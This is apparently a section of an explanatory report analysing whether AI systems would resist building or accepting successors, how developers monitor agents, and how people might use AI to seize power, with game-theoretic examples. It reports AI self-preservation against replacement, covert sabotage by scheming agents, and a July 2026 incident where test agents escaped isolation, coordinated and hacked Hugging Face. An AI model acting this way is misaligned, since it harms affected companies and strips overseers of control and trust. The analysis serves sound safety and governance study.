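In both tests, people had already chosen the successor. Gans and Salib would expect an AI to resist a replacement with different goals, but Gans's argument is about whether an AI would build such a replacement. A closer test would ask a model to train a more capable model and vary whether the new one would share its goals. If Gans's argument applies to today's systems, the model should refuse more often, or do worse work, when the goals differ.

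Developers try to prevent this behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should shape other models only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for. It should not steer them towards its own views about training or try to preserve its own traits. It may decline the work, but it must not secretly corrupt the data.

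Under this instruction, Claude should set aside the preference that Gans and Salib rely on. A model that followed it would help train a successor with different goals if the people in charge wanted one. But a model may not follow the instruction, since training may produce something other than what the developer intended. Even a well-meaning model might pass on its traits by accident, as the owl-loving model did through lists of numbers.

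Secret resistance would be harder to find than open refusal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company might unknowingly automate its research with a "scheming" AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals, and that the AI could gain access to more and more resources as a result. If the AI deliberately spoiled an experiment, the failure might look like an ordinary one.

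Anthropic monitors its AI agents, which carry out tasks on its computers. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of them. These figures don't show why the agents attempted the blocked actions, and many may have been honest mistakes. A monitor that looks for dangerous actions could also easily miss an agent that was deliberately doing poor research.

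### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR investigated and concluded in a separate report, published in August, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering what had happened.

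The episode fits the first part of Bostrom's story quite well. Nobody had asked the agents to take over another company's computers, but access to them was useful for what they were doing. Gans's account of the next part fits less well. Under A2, the claim that gaining power requires power-accumulation capabilities, he expects an AI to need a successor that specialises in power. These agents built no such successor; they already had the skills they needed and added to their strength by working together.

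A defender of A2 could reply that the agents did have power-accumulation capabilities, because the test was about hacking and OpenAI had given them the skills for it. The assumption would then hold as worded, but it would not provide the protection it was supposed to. An agent that already knows how to break into computers has no new agent to fear, so self-regulation gives it no reason to stop.

The agents also gained much less than what Gans means by power, which would have let them keep whatever they took. They had access to one company's systems for a few days before people found out and responded. The incident is good evidence that AIs can gain some power without building a specialist, but it doesn't show that they could gain enough to overpower everyone that way. If most of the steps toward that much power require abilities that only a new model would have, the argument could still apply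 to those steps.

The cooperation matters too, because Gans's model doesn't include coalitions. Hundreds of similar agents can pool their efforts without having to trust a stronger successor.

### Whether progress has levelled off

Salib expected AI progress to level off for a time around human level if AIs could decide whether it continued. So far, progress has sped up at the company that outsiders have examined most closely, and AI's own help seems to be the main reason. This doesn't refute Salib, because people, not AIs, are deciding, and they are choosing to continue, as he warned they might.

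But his reasoning predicts more than a formal decision by AIs. An AI that saw a more capable successor as a threat would have a reason to refuse the work, do it badly or sabotage it. If most capable models were doing this, it would be surprising for progress to double in speed with their help. The acceleration is some evidence that they aren't, or that they aren't doing it effectively.

There are several possible explanations. Models may not think of the risk while fixing a training program. They may also have goals that end with the task, in which case a successor with different goals threatens nothing they care about. Or training may have taught them to leave decisions about successors to people. Each explanation makes Salib's plateau less likely, but developers have aimed only for the third.

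It may also be too early to test Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs that can improve themselves. As McCandlish noted, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An AI that can't build a better successor by itself hasn't reached the point at which Salib expects it to wait.

AIs could gain a say in whether to build their successors, even if nobody decides to give them that role. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Conitzer worries that people will keep approving each step of the process after they have stopped understanding it, because the AI tells them the step is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that the judge would ever overrule the label. If people approve whatever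 the AI recommends, its preference for going ahead or waiting will start to matter.

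## People who give an AI the goal of acquiring power

Gans ends his column by writing that the greater risk is a person who creates an AI to acquire power and succeeds. He doesn't develop the claim there, but his model supports part of it.

In the model, a paperclip AI would have to build the power-accumulation AI, and it declines because it could lose its metal to the new AI. This safeguard doesn't apply if a person builds the power-accumulation AI directly.

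A weaker restraint on self-improvement may remain. If an AI can improve only by employing other AIs, and it wants power for itself, it has reason to avoid creating a stronger successor that would take that power away. It might therefore settle for the abilities its human makers gave it. This restraint offers little protection if those abilities are already enough to overpower everyone, and it fails if the AI values power regardless of who holds it.

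### The maker's own control problem

Gans's three conditions for losing control apply to human makers too. Suppose a general builds a power-accumulation AI so that she can rule her country. Their interests differ because each seeks power for itself. The AI can use everything that she and weaker people hold, and it becomes stronger than she is. Her army doesn't save her because, as Gans points out, a maker of any strength has a control problem if the AI would gain by taking everything.

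A far-sighted general would therefore refrain, just as a far-sighted paperclip AI would. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, discusses "Control Inversion", a similar warning that AI systems will ultimately absorb power from people rather than grant it to them. If every ambitious person believed this, the risk Gans considers greater would be much smaller.

But not everyone will be so cautious. Suppose the general values her present position at 10 and ruling the country at 50, and a disloyal AI would leave her with nothing. She will build the AI if she thinks it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being loyal. If she valued ruling at only 12, she would want a chance above 83 per cent. Most people may value power that little, but the AI will be built even if only one person like the general decides to build it.

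The general may also misjudge the odds that the AI will betray her. Gans's paperclip AI understands all the consequences of improving itself, but a person may see an AI obey in a demonstration and wrongly conclude that it will stay loyal. The coup also makes betrayal easier, because the general can't easily use soldiers to watch over an AI that is meant to let her manage without them.

Rivalry can push even people who understand the risks to give an AI the goal of acquiring power. The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that these firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try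 to win.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost every firm 100, and reaching AGI safely and first is worth 20. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one firm races and 24 per cent if two do, because they cut corners. A firm that stays out while its rival races expects to lose 20. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose about 16. If neither raced, neither would lose anything. In the economists' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can get the others to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off.

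### Market share, national defence and money

A person might also give an AI a goal that merely tends to require power.

For an AI told to win market share, power is only a sub-goal, and the AI can make progress without it by cutting prices or improving the product. If it did need a specialist in coercion, it would risk losing its existing sales, so Gans's argument would give it a reason to hold back. But ordinary business success can bring power without a specialist. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that NVIDIA accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An AI running sales for a company in that position could cripple a customer's business by refusing an order. A target of 40 per cent of the market by December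 would be safer than an instruction to win as much as possible, because it has a limit and a deadline.

An AI told to defend a state may care only about the state's safety, so power is again a sub-goal. But a defence weaker than the attacker is useless, so people have to give the AI power themselves. It then starts out with weapons that a paperclip AI could get only by building a dangerous successor, and self-regulation comes too late to keep it from having them. It is also hard to say how much power is enough. If a neighbouring state gives its own AI the same task, each AI needs more power than the other.

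The goal of earning money without limit is closest to that of making paperclips. The AI can always use more, so it has a lasting reason to seek power, but it also has money to lose if a successor turns on it. Unlike paperclips, money has value only while other people produce goods and accept payment. An AI that wants purchasing power therefore has a reason to keep the economy running, though not necessarily to leave people in charge of it. An AI that wants the largest possible bank balance doesn't have that reason, because it could take over the bank's computers and change the number.

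Unlike an AI whose final goal is power, an AI in any of these three cases stops seeking power once gaining more would hinder its goal more than help it.

### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Suppose any AI the general builds will defeat everyone else and then either obey her or keep the power. She hesitates only because she can't rely on the AI. If researchers learn to make AIs more loyal, she has less reason to hold back.

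| Chance that the AI is loyal | Does she build it? | Chance that the AI rules | Chance that she rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | Yes | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | Yes | 10% | 90% |

If someone is considering using an AI to gain power for herself, raising the chance that it stays loyal from 10 to 30 per cent makes things worse for everyone else, because the AI becomes reliable enough to tempt her but will probably still betray her. At 90 per cent, the likely result is a human dictator, who might at least want people to survive.

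Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that aligning AGI trades one risk for another. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity in pursuit of its own goals, while one that does what its operators want would give them more power than anyone could safely hold. The operators could hardly use an AGI to carry out a long plan unless it was at least partly aligned with them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that the tradeoff is inescapable. Alignment always means alignment with someone, and the people at risk are those whose goals the AI ignores. If an AI properly considered the interests of everyone who matters morally, nobody would be at risk for that reason. But someone with access to its weights could still retrain it. For example, a company might train a model to refuse to help with a coup, and its chief executive might later order the engineers to remove the refusal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum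 and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can undo the safety training of current models. Users without access to the weights can often get around the safety training with carefully worded requests.

They also distinguish an AI that shares someone's present goals (static alignment) from one whose goals change as that person's do (dynamic alignment). Suppose the general orders an AI to capture the capital, then decides she would rather negotiate. A statically aligned AI carries on with the attack. This makes it less useful to a would-be dictator, whose plans will change many times, but also more likely to end up out of everyone's control.

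A very capable AI might protect people by refusing to be misused, and if it held that goal firmly, it would probably succeed most of the time. But customers don't want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI's goals after training. That ability is equally useful to someone who wants to make the goals worse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and much of their evidence comes from language models that are far from AGI. The tradeoff also applies more to technical methods than to rules and institutions. Slowing the race, having outsiders assess models before release, making companies liable for harm and vetting their customers could reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such measures affect misuse more than a sudden AI takeover, because no rule can constrain an AI once it is strong enough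 to overpower everyone.

### How a small group could take control

A coup normally needs many people to follow orders, and it fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined in 2025 whether AI could let a small group seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites their work, warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. A leader already in office could use such an army to stay there (a self-coup). Someone at the company that built the army could train it to obey a different person or group. A foreign enemy could hack it, which would be more attractive than bombing it because the enemy would gain control of the army instead of only disabling it.

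A country or company could also dominate the others by pulling ahead economically. Suppose AI makes growth speed up, so that output doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one. Two countries follow this path, but one is a year ahead. At first, its output is about 9 per cent larger. By the end of the leader's fifteenth year, its output is twice as large, although it is still only one year ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the leader could then make its advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet.

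nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The figure rests largely on gut estimates. It also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend, which removes the general's main reason to hold back. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders pose less of a threat in these estimates because their own governments can see them coming and stop them.

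Control could also pass to a few people without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discusses a future in which voters grow richer and back whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The oligarchs' power is closer to persuasion, which Gans also counts as power, than to seizing resources.

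Governments already use much simpler AI to extend their control. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, describes a study of six systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information, some of them in democracies. The researchers looked at how such systems extend the reach of those in power, reduce the resources needed for control and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The systems don't need to have power as a goal to do this. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI also gives activists ways to organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

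### Whether a careful developer could prevent it

A person who wants an AI to acquire power must either build one or find a developer willing to supply it. Gans later modelled whether a developer that cares about safety could keep unrestricted AI off the market. He made the assumptions as favourable to that developer as he could. *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* explains that the model assumes AGI is possible, a safe version is cheap to make, and some funders will give up profit for safety. The organisation they fund tries to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI, but it has to cover its costs. For-profit firms can also develop AGI. Some customers will pay extra for an unrestricted version, while others don't care.

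Suppose there are 100 customers, each willing to pay £4 for safe AGI. Thirty of them would pay £10 for the unrestricted version, another 30 would pay £6, and the remaining 40 would still pay £4. AGI costs £150 to develop and nothing to supply.

| Sellers and prices | Unrestricted users | For-profit firm's revenue | Careful developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm alone: safe £4, unrestricted £10 | 30 | £580 | None |
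| Careful developer alone: safe £4 | 0 | None | £400 |
| Both: safe £2.50, unrestricted £4.50 | 60 | £270 | £100 |
| Both: safe £1, unrestricted £7 | 30 | £210 | £70 |

If the for-profit firm has the market to itself, it sells both versions, because this lets it charge the keenest customers more. It would earn £580 from winning the race to AGI, while the careful developer would earn at most £400. The firm can therefore spend more on the race and will probably win.

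If the careful developer wins anyway, the firm can still enter the market, and in this example it makes a profit even if the safe version is free. When the safe version costs £2.50, the firm does best by cutting its price to £4.50, and twice as many people use unrestricted AGI as when the firm had no competitor. The careful developer could bring the number back down to 30 by charging less than £2, but then it would earn under £140 and could not recover its £150. Gans concludes that if competition is inevitable, the careful developer does best not to try very hard to win.

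The explanation changed slightly between versions of the paper. The abstract of the working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, says the careful developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit unrestricted AGI once it has competitors. The published version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, attributes the failure to prohibitive cost.

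The result depends on rivals finding it profitable to enter the market. If AGI cost £300 to develop, a firm that expected to earn only £270 would stay out, and a careful developer that built AGI first could keep unrestricted AGI off the market. Gans thinks entry is more likely. His measure of harm also favours the careful developer, because it counts how much unrestricted AGI people use, when one determined customer may be enough for a seizure of power.

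Real developers may not stay as committed as the one in the model. Restrepo and Lehr (2025) write that leading AI firms claim to pursue both profit and social welfare, and that OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Harvard Law Review, cites this as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted from its original commitments.

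Gans infers that lasting safety would require a global, government-run project. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a single government, because in their model a public project that puts safety first encourages private firms to be more careful too. Rivals respond to a careful competitor by slowing down in their model, but by cutting prices in Gans's. Either kind of public project would also need protection from the government running it, since nonplus estimates that heads of government account for most of the risk.
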